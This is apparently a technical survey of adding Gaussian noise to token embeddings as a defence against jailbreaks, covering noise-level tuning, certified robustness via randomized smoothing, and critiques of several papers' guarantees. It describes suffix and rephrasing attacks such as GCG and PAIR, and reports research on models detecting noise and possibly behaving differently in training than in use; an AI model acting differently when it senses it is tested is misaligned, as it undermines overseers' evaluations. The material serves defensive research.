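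Adversarial training on embeddings uses a similar rule. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* limits perturbations to 5% of the average embedding length for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 7.5% for Zephyr-7B, and 10% for Gemma and Phi-3-mini. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* takes the average over the tokens in each training batch instead of the whole vocabulary. This is sensible because many vocabulary entries rarely occur, and their embeddings may have unusual lengths.

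These percentages don't apply to random noise, because an attack points entirely in the most damaging direction. By the earlier first-order estimate, random noise on one token with d = 4,096 must be about 64 times as long as an attack to change the loss as much. An attack at 5% of the embedding's length would correspond to noise more than three times as long as the embedding. The estimate is unreliable at that size, but it suggests that random noise of 5 to 10% would be very mild.

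NoiseFiT also ties its noise to the strength of the signal, in its case the spread of values in a hidden state.

### Does the noise change the token?

One way to judge a noise level is to check whether it flips any tokens, meaning that a token's noised embedding is closer to another vocabulary entry than to its own. In the Alpaca texts that Jain and colleagues sampled, no tokens flipped up to α = 15, the largest noise scale they used in training, and a few flipped from α = 25.

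Flips are rare because only the part of the noise that points towards another token counts. That part has a standard deviation of σ, and it must exceed half the distance D between the two embeddings. The probability of this is

1 − Φ(D/(2σ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. At σ = 0.04, the top of RESTA's isotropic range, the noise would have to carry the vector 0.71 towards the other token, nearly 18 standard deviations. For practical purposes this never happens, even though the same noise moves a Vicuna embedding by 2.9 in total.

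Small noise can move a token's embedding closer to another token's only if the two are already very close. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour, taking distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. The paper's perturbations change each coordinate by at most 0.001 or 0.002, and it describes the closest pair as 30 times further apart than the smaller limit. But a vector has to move only halfway to be equally close to its neighbour, so the margin is about 15 times that limit, which is still ample.

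Jain and colleagues also added noise to every entry in LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At most 0.4% flipped even at high noise levels, but roughly 110 had already flipped at α = 1, where a token in a 512-token text moves by only 0.026. These included ordinary words such as "eggs", "chair" and "multiple". This is hard to reconcile with the absence of flips in the Alpaca texts, where a word like "multiple" must have occurred. Since raising the noise added so few flips, rounding errors or near-duplicate embeddings may have caused most of the flips.

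If each noised vector is still closest to its original token's embedding, a program could recover the prompt exactly, including an attacker's suffix, by replacing each vector with the nearest vocabulary entry. RESTA can still disrupt the suffix because Vicuna performs no such lookup and never learned to remove the noise.

This complicates combining noise in training with noise at answering time. A model trained with enough noise might learn to interpret its input despite the noise, and the suffix could then work again. The training could also make the model less sensitive to the suffix. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

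Some privacy methods add noise in order to change the tokens. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) describes one that hides a user's words from the company running the model. The method adds noise to a token's embedding, lists every other token that is closer to the original than the noised vector is, and sends one of those instead. If embeddings have equal length and lie at right angles to each other, this list stays empty until the noise is about 1.4 times as long as the embedding. The noise must be about ten times longer still to move the vector closer to another token than to the original, because that also depends on the noise's direction, while the list depends only on its length.

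### Sweeping over noise levels

Noise can ruin a model's answers at levels well below those that flip a token, so running the whole defence at several levels and plotting attack success against utility is more informative. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* includes such a sweep for adversarial perturbations. The researchers trained seven versions of Gemma with perturbation limits from 0.125% to 30% of the average embedding length, and also varied a second training setting. The results ranged from a highly robust model that had lost all its utility on MMLU to one that was slightly better on MMLU and slightly less robust than the original model.

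The result of a sweep depends on which utility test is used. With RESTA's hard directional noise on Vicuna, raising σ from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the AlpacaEval score by fewer than three points but the IFEval score by 13.

Arithmetic is another good test because one wrong digit spoils a calculation, whereas a slightly different word rarely spoils an essay. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) studies models that reason with vectors representing whole sentences. Adding noise to these vectors lowered accuracy faster on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on the other task tested. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also found GSM8K more sensitive than ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles.

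The levels in a sweep also need to be close together, because accuracy can collapse suddenly. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* added noise just before the output of a model that reasons in words. Low levels of noise had no effect, but at higher levels accuracy dropped sharply. The model always picks the token with the highest score, so noise changes nothing until it is large enough to give a different token the highest score. When the model reasoned in hidden vectors instead, without picking a token at each step, accuracy began to fall almost as soon as any noise was added.

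The drop can be steep. Suppose a short calculation has 20 tokens, and at each position the leading token is ahead of its only rival by three times the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between their scores. The leading token stays ahead in 99.9% of draws, so if the noise is independent at each position, all 20 tokens stay the same 97% of the time. Noise that is 50% stronger reduces this to 63%, and noise three times as strong reduces it to 3%. A sweep that tripled σ at each step could therefore miss the levels between harmless and ruinous noise.

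These percentages don't apply directly to RESTA, because its noise enters at the other end of the network and stays the same from token to token. RESTA's vote over ten copies should also delay the collapse, so a noise level tuned with ten copies may be too high for one.

### Levels that depend on the input

A single noise level σ may not suit every input. In randomized smoothing for images, guarantees against large changes require large noise, but small noise gives better accuracy when the guarantee has to cover only small changes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) therefore uses one network to predict the best σ for each image and a second to classify the image with noise at that level.

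If a small change to the image can also change the noise level σ, an attacker can push σ to a level at which the defence fails. Sun et al. prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant around each input. They therefore apply randomized smoothing to the σ predictor as well, so that small changes to the image cannot alter its output.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method achieved relative gains over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. Prediction took 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing with one σ.

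This would be difficult to apply to prompts, because an attacker who adds a suffix changes the input by far more than a small distance and may also change its length. NEFTune's rule already makes σ depend on the number of tokens, so an attacker could easily change σ by adding filler text. A defender without a stable predictor is probably better off with a fixed σ.

### Noise can weaken refusals

RESTA relies on noise damaging the jailbreak more than the refusal. But refusing also depends on the model's internal computations, which strong enough noise can damage too.

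The clearest measurements come from models that take both images and text. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images given to three such models. They measured helpfulness with MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images, and safety with 1,200 text prompts that tend to produce toxic replies. They counted an attack as successful if any of the reply's toxicity scores exceeded 0.5.

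| Measure | InternVL2-8B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, clean images | 59.9% | 33.0% | 26.7% |
| Helpfulness, noisy images | 54.4% | 31.3% | 24.0% |
| Attack success, clean images | 50.5% | 57.7% | 34.8% |
| Attack success, noisy images | 57.2% | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Attack success after safety training with noise, clean images | 29.9% | 43.6% | 16.0% |
| Attack success after safety training with noise, noisy images | 34.5% | 42.3% | 16.5% |

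Noise made all three models less helpful and more toxic. The increase in toxicity is small enough to be chance for LLaVA, but not for the other two.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the part of each model that processes images, using 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones. They added noise to 70% of the training images, with a standard deviation picked at random between 0.01 and 0.15. After fine-tuning, noise made little difference to MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, and it raised the success rate of attacks on InternVL2 by 4.6 points, compared with 6.7 before.

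Safety training on an existing dataset without noise left InternVL2 much more vulnerable, and attack success rose from 27.7% on clean images to 39.9% on noisy ones. The two datasets also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. It still shows that a model can look safe on clean inputs and lose much of that safety under noise.

Image noise passes through a separate encoder before it reaches the language model, so it may act differently from noise on text embeddings. However, changing a language model's hidden states directly can have a similar effect. *The Rogue Scalpel* tests activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to those states to change the model's behaviour. Even a vector in a random direction raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Embedding noise might do less harm, because steering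 usually adds the same vector at every token, so its effects can build up where independent noise would partly cancel.

Adding noise to token embeddings can also disrupt a model's internal workings in ways that replacing tokens does not. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares these two ways of corrupting a prompt to find which parts of a model matter for a task. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the embeddings, one attention head in the first layer appeared to hurt performance, which contradicted earlier research on that head. The effect did not appear when they replaced tokens instead. They suspect that the noise gives the early layers inputs unlike those in training, but they call the evidence tentative.

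This is consistent with the jailbreak results, since noise can weaken refusals slightly and still help by disrupting the adversarial suffix. But Hase and colleagues did not test harmful requests without an attack. If a model already refuses almost all of these, noise can hardly improve its refusals, so a defender should check that the chosen σ does not make it comply more often.

### Models can recognise the noise

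A model may also be able to tell that its input is noisy, which complicates the choice of noise level. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model two sentences, added Gaussian noise to the activations of one, and asked which sentence had the added noise. Once the noise was strong enough, all eight models were at least about 80% accurate, and most reached 100%.

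To check that the noise was not simply drawing the models towards the disturbed sentence, the researchers also asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. As the noise level rose, every model began to detect the noise before starting to fail these questions.

| Model | Highest σ with no effect on guesses | Highest σ with at least 95% on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
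| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Noise tolerance varied almost 70-fold between models, and size does not explain it. Qwen3-32B tolerated about 16 times as much noise as Gemma4-31B, which has nearly as many parameters. This is further evidence against copying σ from one model to another.

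Most of the models could also detect noise without a second sentence for comparison. When shown one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed, no model answered yes for more than 12.6% of clean sentences. At the highest noise levels in the table, most answered yes for at least 95.9% of noisy sentences. Olmo3.1-32B was an exception and rarely answered yes, although it could identify which of two sentences was noisy.

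The researchers worry that a model could use such signals to distinguish training from ordinary use and behave differently in each. NEFTune, for example, adds noise during fine-tuning but not afterwards. Adding noise only in safety tests, or only in ordinary use, creates a similar difference. The safest course is to test the model with exactly the noise that will be present in ordinary use.

The experiments added noise inside every layer, not to the input embeddings. When the researchers added noise to only the first third of the layers, the models located it slightly more accurately, so they might well detect noise on the embeddings too. There is no evidence yet that detecting the noise changes whether a model refuses.

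### A procedure for choosing σ

The following steps put these considerations together for a defence at answering time. The numbers are invented.

1. Collect a few thousand ordinary prompts and average the lengths of their token embeddings. Suppose that d = 4,096 and the average length is 1.2. Noise as long as the average embedding then has σ = 1.2/64, or about 0.019.
2. Gather jailbreak prompts from two kinds of attack, such as GCG and PAIR, along with plain harmful requests and ordinary tasks. The tasks should include exact instructions and arithmetic. Set aside a separate group of GCG and PAIR prompts about different harmful requests, and every prompt from a third kind of attack.
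3. Fix a utility floor before looking at any results. In this example, the model must keep at least 85% of its undefended score on every task.
4. Run the complete defence at a range of noise levels, with the same number of copies as it will use in service.

| Noise length ÷ embedding length | σ | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | Plain harmful requests answered | Chat quality | Exact instructions | Arithmetic |
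|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92% | 80% | 1% | 60% | 48% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 85% | 77% | 1% | 60% | 47% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 55% | 69% | 1% | 59% | 46% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.019 | 12% | 52% | 2% | 58% | 43% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 0.028 | 4% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 36% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.038 | 3% | 35% | 9% | 47% | 29% | 30% |

5. Discard every level that breaks the floor. At σ = 0.028, chat quality is still acceptable, but the model keeps only 75% of its score on exact instructions and 69% on arithmetic. It also answers five times as many plain harmful requests as it did without noise. The best remaining level is σ = 0.019. Since arithmetic falls steeply just above it, a few extra levels between 0.019 and 0.028 would show whether there is room for slightly more noise.
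6. Test the chosen level once on the prompts set aside in step 2. Suppose that GCG now succeeds 15% of the time and the third attack 60%. The 60% is the better guide to an attack that the defender has not anticipated.

If the engineer changes σ after seeing these last results, the prompts have become part of the tuning data, and the next test needs new ones. It also needs many prompts, because even if none of 100 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

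## Can embedding noise guarantee robustness?

Tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to try, so a defence that stops 100 known jailbreaks may still fail against the next one. A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the model's answer. Gaussian noise makes such proofs possible for any model, including language models. But at σ = 0.04, the top of RESTA's isotropic range, the radius is very probably too small to cover replacing a single word. Guarantees that cover whole words need either much larger noise that the model was trained on or a different kind of noise.

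### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, which assigns an input x to one of several classes. From it they build a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often on copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. They prove that g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than

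R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that f returns the most common class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

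The proof uses the fact that the noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, so an attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most noisy vectors could have come from either. Since f receives only the noisy vector, it gives the same output whichever cloud the vector came from, and the vote can't change much.

Suppose that the classes are "refuse" and "comply", that σ = 0.04, and that f refuses on 99% of the noisy copies. The vectors on which f complies then make up 1% of the cloud. The attacker gains most if those vectors all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, 2.33σ from x, because every step then leads straight towards them. Even in this worst case, the share of refusals after the move is

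Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A move of 0.04 lowers the share from 99% to 91%, and a move of 0.08 lowers it to 63%. The share reaches 50% at the certified radius, which is 0.04 × 2.33, or about 0.093.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a language model of any size. It can't be improved without more information about f, because Cohen and colleagues show that for any longer change, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer. The theorem guarantees that the vote stays the same, but not that any single run of the model does or that the answer is correct. If most of the noisy copies comply with a harmful request, the vote will still favor complying after any change short enough for the theorem to cover.

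A useful radius also requires a model that stays accurate on noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained their image classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and for 49% they could certify the correct label within a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%, achieved with σ = 1.00, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

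### How many votes does a guarantee need?

The defender can't calculate p_A exactly for a large network and has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues use a small first sample to guess the most common class, then a larger, fresh sample to find a lower bound on its probability. If the network assigns that class to all n copies in the second sample, then p_A is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α, because a smaller p_A would produce that result with probability less than α.

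Even if all ten of RESTA's copies voted the same way, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.05^(1/10), or 0.74. The radius would then be 0.026 instead of 0.093.

| Unanimous votes | Proven p_A (95% confidence) | Certified radius at σ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.99970 | 0.137 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 0.161 |

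Proving that p_A is at least 0.99 takes 299 unanimous votes. Further votes extend the radius slowly, by less than half when the count rises from 1,000 to 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each ImageNet image, which took 110 seconds per image. A language model with billions of parameters would need far more computation. Hase and colleagues offer no certificate for RESTA.

### Is one replaced word within the radius?

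The distance in the theorem is the Euclidean length of the change to all the token embeddings, taken as one vector. For the guarantee to cover the replacement of one word, R must exceed the distance between the old word's embedding and the new word's.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports BERT-tiny distances as differences in a single coordinate. Euclidean distance is never smaller, so using these figures favours the defender. Even so, the closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the ten-vote radius of 0.026 therefore covers no replacement.

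The radius of 0.093 probably doesn't cover any replacement either. A quarter of the tokens have a neighbour within that distance, but the published distances measure only the coordinate where two embeddings differ most, and BERT-tiny has 128 coordinates. If the differences between two embeddings are roughly normally distributed, the largest is about 2.8 standard deviations and the Euclidean distance is √128, or about 11.3, standard deviations. Euclidean distances would then be about four times the published ones, which puts the closest pair about 0.12 apart and the median token about 0.42 from its nearest neighbour. Nearest neighbours are also the easiest replacements to cover, and an attacker can choose from the whole vocabulary. Replacing k words at a distance D each moves the input by D√k, so ten replacements need a radius about three times as large as one does.

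These figures are only an illustration because they apply a σ from Vicuna's range to a much smaller model. But the problem remains when everything is measured in embedding lengths, which removes the dependence on scale. A typical replacement moves an embedding by about 1.4 times its length. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 3.8σ, so covering this replacement requires a σ of 0.37 embedding lengths in every coordinate. With d = 4,096, the noise vector would be about 24 times as long as the embedding. A noised embedding comes closer to another token than to its own when the noise is only 14.4 times as long.

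Guaranteeing robustness against arbitrary word replacements requires so much noise that a single noisy embedding no longer identifies its word. A classifier trained on heavy noise can still work on film reviews, because many words in a review express the same verdict and the classifier can combine them. Heavy noise is more damaging to an instruction such as "delete the second file, not the first", where losing a single word can change the meaning.

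Certificates that don't use Gaussian noise can be just as narrow. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) bounds how far a disturbance can spread in a small state-space model, which reads text while updating an internal state. In the experiments, the certificate covered changes of up to 0.0001 in each coordinate, well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. The paper treats this comparison as a rough guide, since a typo changes one position a lot while the certificate covers small changes at every position.

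### Fitting text to the theorem

Besides the large distances between tokens, another difficulty is that the theorem compares x with x + δ, which must have the same number of coordinates, but a suffix makes the prompt longer. A defender can solve this by padding every prompt with blanks to a fixed length, such as 500 tokens. An attacker who appends 20 tokens to a 300-token prompt then replaces 20 blanks and leaves the length unchanged. The distance between the original and attacked prompts still includes the full difference between a blank and each suffix token, so padding makes the theorem applicable but does not make the perturbation any smaller.

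The theorem also requires a class label, but a chat model returns a long text. Treating each possible answer as its own class works badly. If each token of a 200-token answer independently has a 99% chance of staying the same under noise, the whole answer stays the same only 13% of the time. The usual procedure assumes the worst case, in which the second most likely answer has the remaining 87%, so it would certify nothing.

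Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a separate judge to reduce each answer to a label, such as harmful or harmless, or to one of a robot's possible commands. The certificate covers only this label, so the wording can vary. Its usefulness depends on the judge's accuracy, because a harmful answer that the judge consistently misses would receive a valid certificate of harmlessness.

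Without using labels, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's internal features over many noisy copies of an image and proves a lower limit on their cosine similarity to the clean features under attack. If noisy and clean features have an average similarity of 0.98, an attack of length σ can't push the averaged features below a similarity of 0.82. For a language model, this guarantee wouldn't show whether features that similar always lead to the same decision about refusing.

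### Text-CRS and changes to whole words

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies text classifiers against synonym replacement, word reordering, word insertion and word deletion. It uses a different type of noise for each operation.

For synonyms, the noise replaces each word with a randomly chosen synonym, and closer synonyms are more likely. The radius is the total number of steps, across all words, that replacements can move down each word's list of synonyms, ranked from closest to farthest. A radius of 200 for a 50-word text means an attacker could replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms without changing the label. For reordering, the noise shuffles words within randomly chosen groups. For deletion, it blanks out each word with a fixed probability and shuffles the entire text.

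The method uses Gaussian embedding noise to handle insertions. It pads every text to a fixed length, so inserted words push the same number of tokens off the end. It then treats an insertion as two changes, a new word order and new embeddings in the last positions. It shuffles the whole text at random so that the original order makes no difference. To handle the new embeddings, it adds Gaussian noise to all the embeddings and applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues directly.

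The researchers tested news articles on one of four topics, and favourable or unfavourable Amazon reviews and IMDB film reviews. They certified 500 texts per dataset, using 100,000 noisy copies of each text. These are the results for BERT at the lowest of three noise levels (σ = 0.5 for the Gaussian noise).

| Operation | Noise | News | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | None | 93.7% | 94.4% | 91.5% |
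| Synonyms | Random synonyms | 92.8% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| Reordering | Shuffling within groups | 95.6% | 94.8% | 92.2% |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise and full shuffle | 93.6% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Deletion | Random blanks and full shuffle | 94.6% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

Some certified accuracies are higher than the ordinary accuracy, probably by chance, since a score from 500 texts has a standard error of about one percentage point. The loss of accuracy is still impressively small. With the strongest Gaussian noise (σ = 1.5), certified accuracy for insertion on IMDB was 84.0%.

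That result depended on training. BERT fine-tuned directly on IMDB reviews with noise of σ = 1.5 reached 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Starting from a version already trained with σ = 0.1 raised this to 84%. A chat model never trained with such noise would presumably do badly too.

It is hard to tell from the high percentages how many words the guarantee covers, because Zhang and colleagues count a text as certified if the classifier labels it correctly and the method can prove robustness within some radius, however small. To interpret the insertion radius, they measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours in BERT's embedding space. A radius of 2 covered about 53% of the changes from a word to one of its five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of the changes to one of its 50 nearest. An attacker who inserts an unrelated word, or several words, is more likely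 to exceed this radius.

Even these percentages may be too high for insertion, because they rest on the assumption that the new word is similar to the one it displaces. In a short text, the tokens pushed off the end are blanks, which Text-CRS represents by vectors of zeros, so the distance equals the length of the inserted word's embedding.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Text-CRS on texts from real attacks that had fooled the ordinary classifiers. It gave certified correct labels to 88.0% of the texts from TextFooler, a synonym attack, and to between 77.1% and 79.3% of those from two insertion attacks. The insertion method alone, which uses Gaussian noise, averaged 78.1% across all five attacks. A defender who doesn't know which operation to expect could therefore use Gaussian noise for everything, with a moderate loss of certified accuracy.

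Jailbreaks are a harder problem because the insertion certificate requires shuffling all the words of the input. Shuffling a review usually leaves its verdict recognisable, but shuffling a request can reverse its meaning or make it impossible to follow. The certificate therefore doesn't apply to a chat model that has to answer the prompt.

### Combining token selection with Gaussian noise

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applies embedding noise to models that generate text. The method, DCRS, selects a random subset of the prompt's tokens and adds Gaussian noise to embeddings. Its certificate accounts for both how many tokens the attacker changed and how far those changes moved the embeddings. Padding the prompt with dummy tokens turns an added suffix into a replacement of fixed length, so the certificate covers any suffix within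 that length.

DCRS is meant to fix a weakness in certificates that only count changed tokens. If a guarantee allows three changed tokens, replacing "film" with "movie" uses up as much of the allowance as replacing it with a fragment of a jailbreak. DCRS also accounts for embedding distance, so the smaller change uses up less of the allowance. But distance is an imperfect guide to harm, since words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings.

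### The case against Gaussian noise

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* that Gaussian noise is unsuitable for language. They consider additive noise ill-defined for tokens because tokens are discrete. They also warn that noise can destroy a prompt's meaning, or give the model inputs unlike any it was trained on, before the certified radius is large enough to be useful.

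Their alternative is to hide tokens. The defence leaves the system prompt and chat template intact, picks a random subset of the user's tokens and blocks attention to the rest. It repeats this many times, classifies each result as a refusal or compliance, and takes the majority. Unlike deletion, blocking attention keeps every remaining token in its original position, and it avoids a mask symbol that the model wasn't trained on. They also fine-tune the model to make the right safety decision when a random share of the tokens is missing.

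On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 70% of the user's tokens visible, this reduced the attack success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, from 72.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%, while accuracy with SmoothLLM was 74.3%. These are strong results against the attacks tested.

The guarantee itself does not hold. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG, based on the condition

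p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

where ρ is the probability that a random subset contains none of the changed tokens. Their own proof, however, arrives at a stricter condition:

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

If 70% of the tokens are visible and the attacker changes one, ρ is 0.3. The stricter condition requires a difference of more than 1.4 between two probabilities, which is impossible. An example confirms that the looser condition is wrong. Suppose a model always refuses unless it sees one trigger word. Without the trigger, every vote is a refusal, and the looser condition certifies the prompt against one changed token. But if an attacker replaces a word with the trigger, the trigger is visible in 70% of the subsets, so most votes are to comply.

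Even the looser condition can't produce the reported radius. With the numbers Cheng and colleagues use, 100,000 unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence, it would certify at most seven changed tokens. The drop in attack success rate doesn't depend on the theorem, so it is still good evidence about the attacks they tried.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) hide random words, fill the gaps with synonyms and discard the versions whose meaning has drifted. Their condition, p_A − p_B > 2γ(1 − ρ), has the correct factor of two. The value γ, between 0 and 1, describes how much filling the gaps can add to the damage. With γ = 1, the condition matches the proof by Cheng and colleagues. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, but the certificate is then only as sound as the evidence for that value.

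With the correct condition and γ = 1, hiding tokens certifies nothing unless more than half of them are hidden. With 30% visible, it can certify robustness to one changed token, and with 10% visible, to at most six. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU was 68.3% with 90% of the tokens visible, 56.1% with 30% and 34.2% with 10%. Hiding tokens therefore has much the same trade-off as Gaussian noise, because limiting the influence of a changed word means hiding unchanged words too, which lowers accuracy.

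Gaussian noise is added to the embeddings, not the tokens, so the claim that it is ill-defined for language is also too strong. Replacing one token with another shifts one embedding to another, and the theorem applies exactly to such shifts. Text-CRS obtained certificates in this way. A better objection is that these shifts are very long, so certifying them depends on how much noise the model can tolerate.

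### Text and images together

When a prompt includes an image, a defender can add Gaussian noise to the image and token noise to the text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for LLaVA-Guard, which labels combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. The token noise replaces each token in the suffix with a random one 25% of the time. The researchers tested 400 memes in which the text and the picture each seemed safe alone but were unsafe together.

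Separate certificates for text and images would not be enough, because Delattre and colleagues prove that an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the decision by altering both inputs. Their joint certificate accounts for the worst combination. Among 100 memes that at least one of the methods could certify, it covered suffixes of 3.07 tokens on average, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that ignored changes to the image. Its image radius was 3.76, compared with 3.99 for images alone.

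Three tokens is far short of the 20 or so that a GCG suffix may contain. For suffixes of five or more tokens, the method could certify almost none of the memes. For changes anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens, because altering one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe. Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

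Even these radii depend on a very cautious decision rule. The filter labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, would be labelled unsafe. Delattre and colleagues took this threshold from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which derives tight certificates for defences that add noise to text. This low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to hide an unsafe input, because the filter catches it even if only a tiny share of copies look unsafe. But the filter also rejects a harmless input if noise makes one in 10,000 copies look unsafe, so it could block many ordinary requests.

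## How is embedding noise combined with other defences?

Other defences might make up for some weaknesses of embedding noise. RESTA stopped nearly all suffix attacks on Vicuna but far fewer attacks that rephrased the request, and the amount of noise a model can tolerate rarely guarantees robustness to the replacement of a whole word. A developer can combine noise with adversarial training, hide suspicious words as well as adding noise to their embeddings, or put a filter in front of the model. Some of these combinations did well in tests, but it is often unclear how much the noise contributed.

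### FreeLB starts from noise and makes it harmful

Adversarial training uses a perturbation that an algorithm has searched for, and the search usually starts from a random point. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used this procedure for each batch of training texts:

1. Look up the embeddings and draw a random number between −ε and ε for each of their N coordinates. Divide these numbers by √N to get the starting perturbation.
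2. Run the model on the perturbed embeddings and compute the loss. One backward pass then gives both the gradient for the weights, which the algorithm saves, and the gradient for the perturbation.
3. Move the perturbation a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If it is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K passes, then update the weights once with the average of the saved gradients.

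Here is an example with two coordinates, ε = 1 and steps of length 0.5. Suppose the random start is (0.3, −0.2) and the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first step leads to (0.6, 0.2). A second step in the same direction leads to (0.9, 0.6), which has length 1.08, so the algorithm shrinks it to (0.83, 0.55).

FreeLB's starting perturbation has the same formula as NEFTune's noise, with ε in place of α. With K = 1, FreeLB would train only on that random start and be identical to NEFTune. With K = 3, a third of the training signal comes from random noise and the rest from perturbations adjusted using the gradient.

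Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They also measured robustness in embedding space, using 2,000 gradient steps to find the worst small perturbation of each test input. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the median rise in loss was 0.0102 for ordinary RoBERTa, 0.0057 after standard adversarial training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. On a task that tests whether sentences are grammatical, FreeLB reduced the rise from 0.0006 to 0.0001, while standard adversarial training increased it to 0.0128. FreeLB therefore made the loss flatter around the test inputs, but these perturbations were too small to represent a changed word.

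### Does the search beat random noise?

Jain and colleagues compared FreeLB with NEFTune by fine-tuning LLaMA-1-7B on Evol-Instruct. With ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate was 62.30% without any perturbation, 63.48% with FreeLB and 67.45% with NEFTune's random noise. They had tuned FreeLB's settings first, so poor defaults alone do not explain its lower win rate.

This comparison doesn't show which method makes a model more robust, because the judge scored only answers to unaltered prompts. A model trained adversarially could converse slightly worse and still resist attacks much better. The ranking on conversation is also uncertain, because FreeLB's gain of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard error of one such score, about 1.7 points, and the comparison covered only one model and one dataset.

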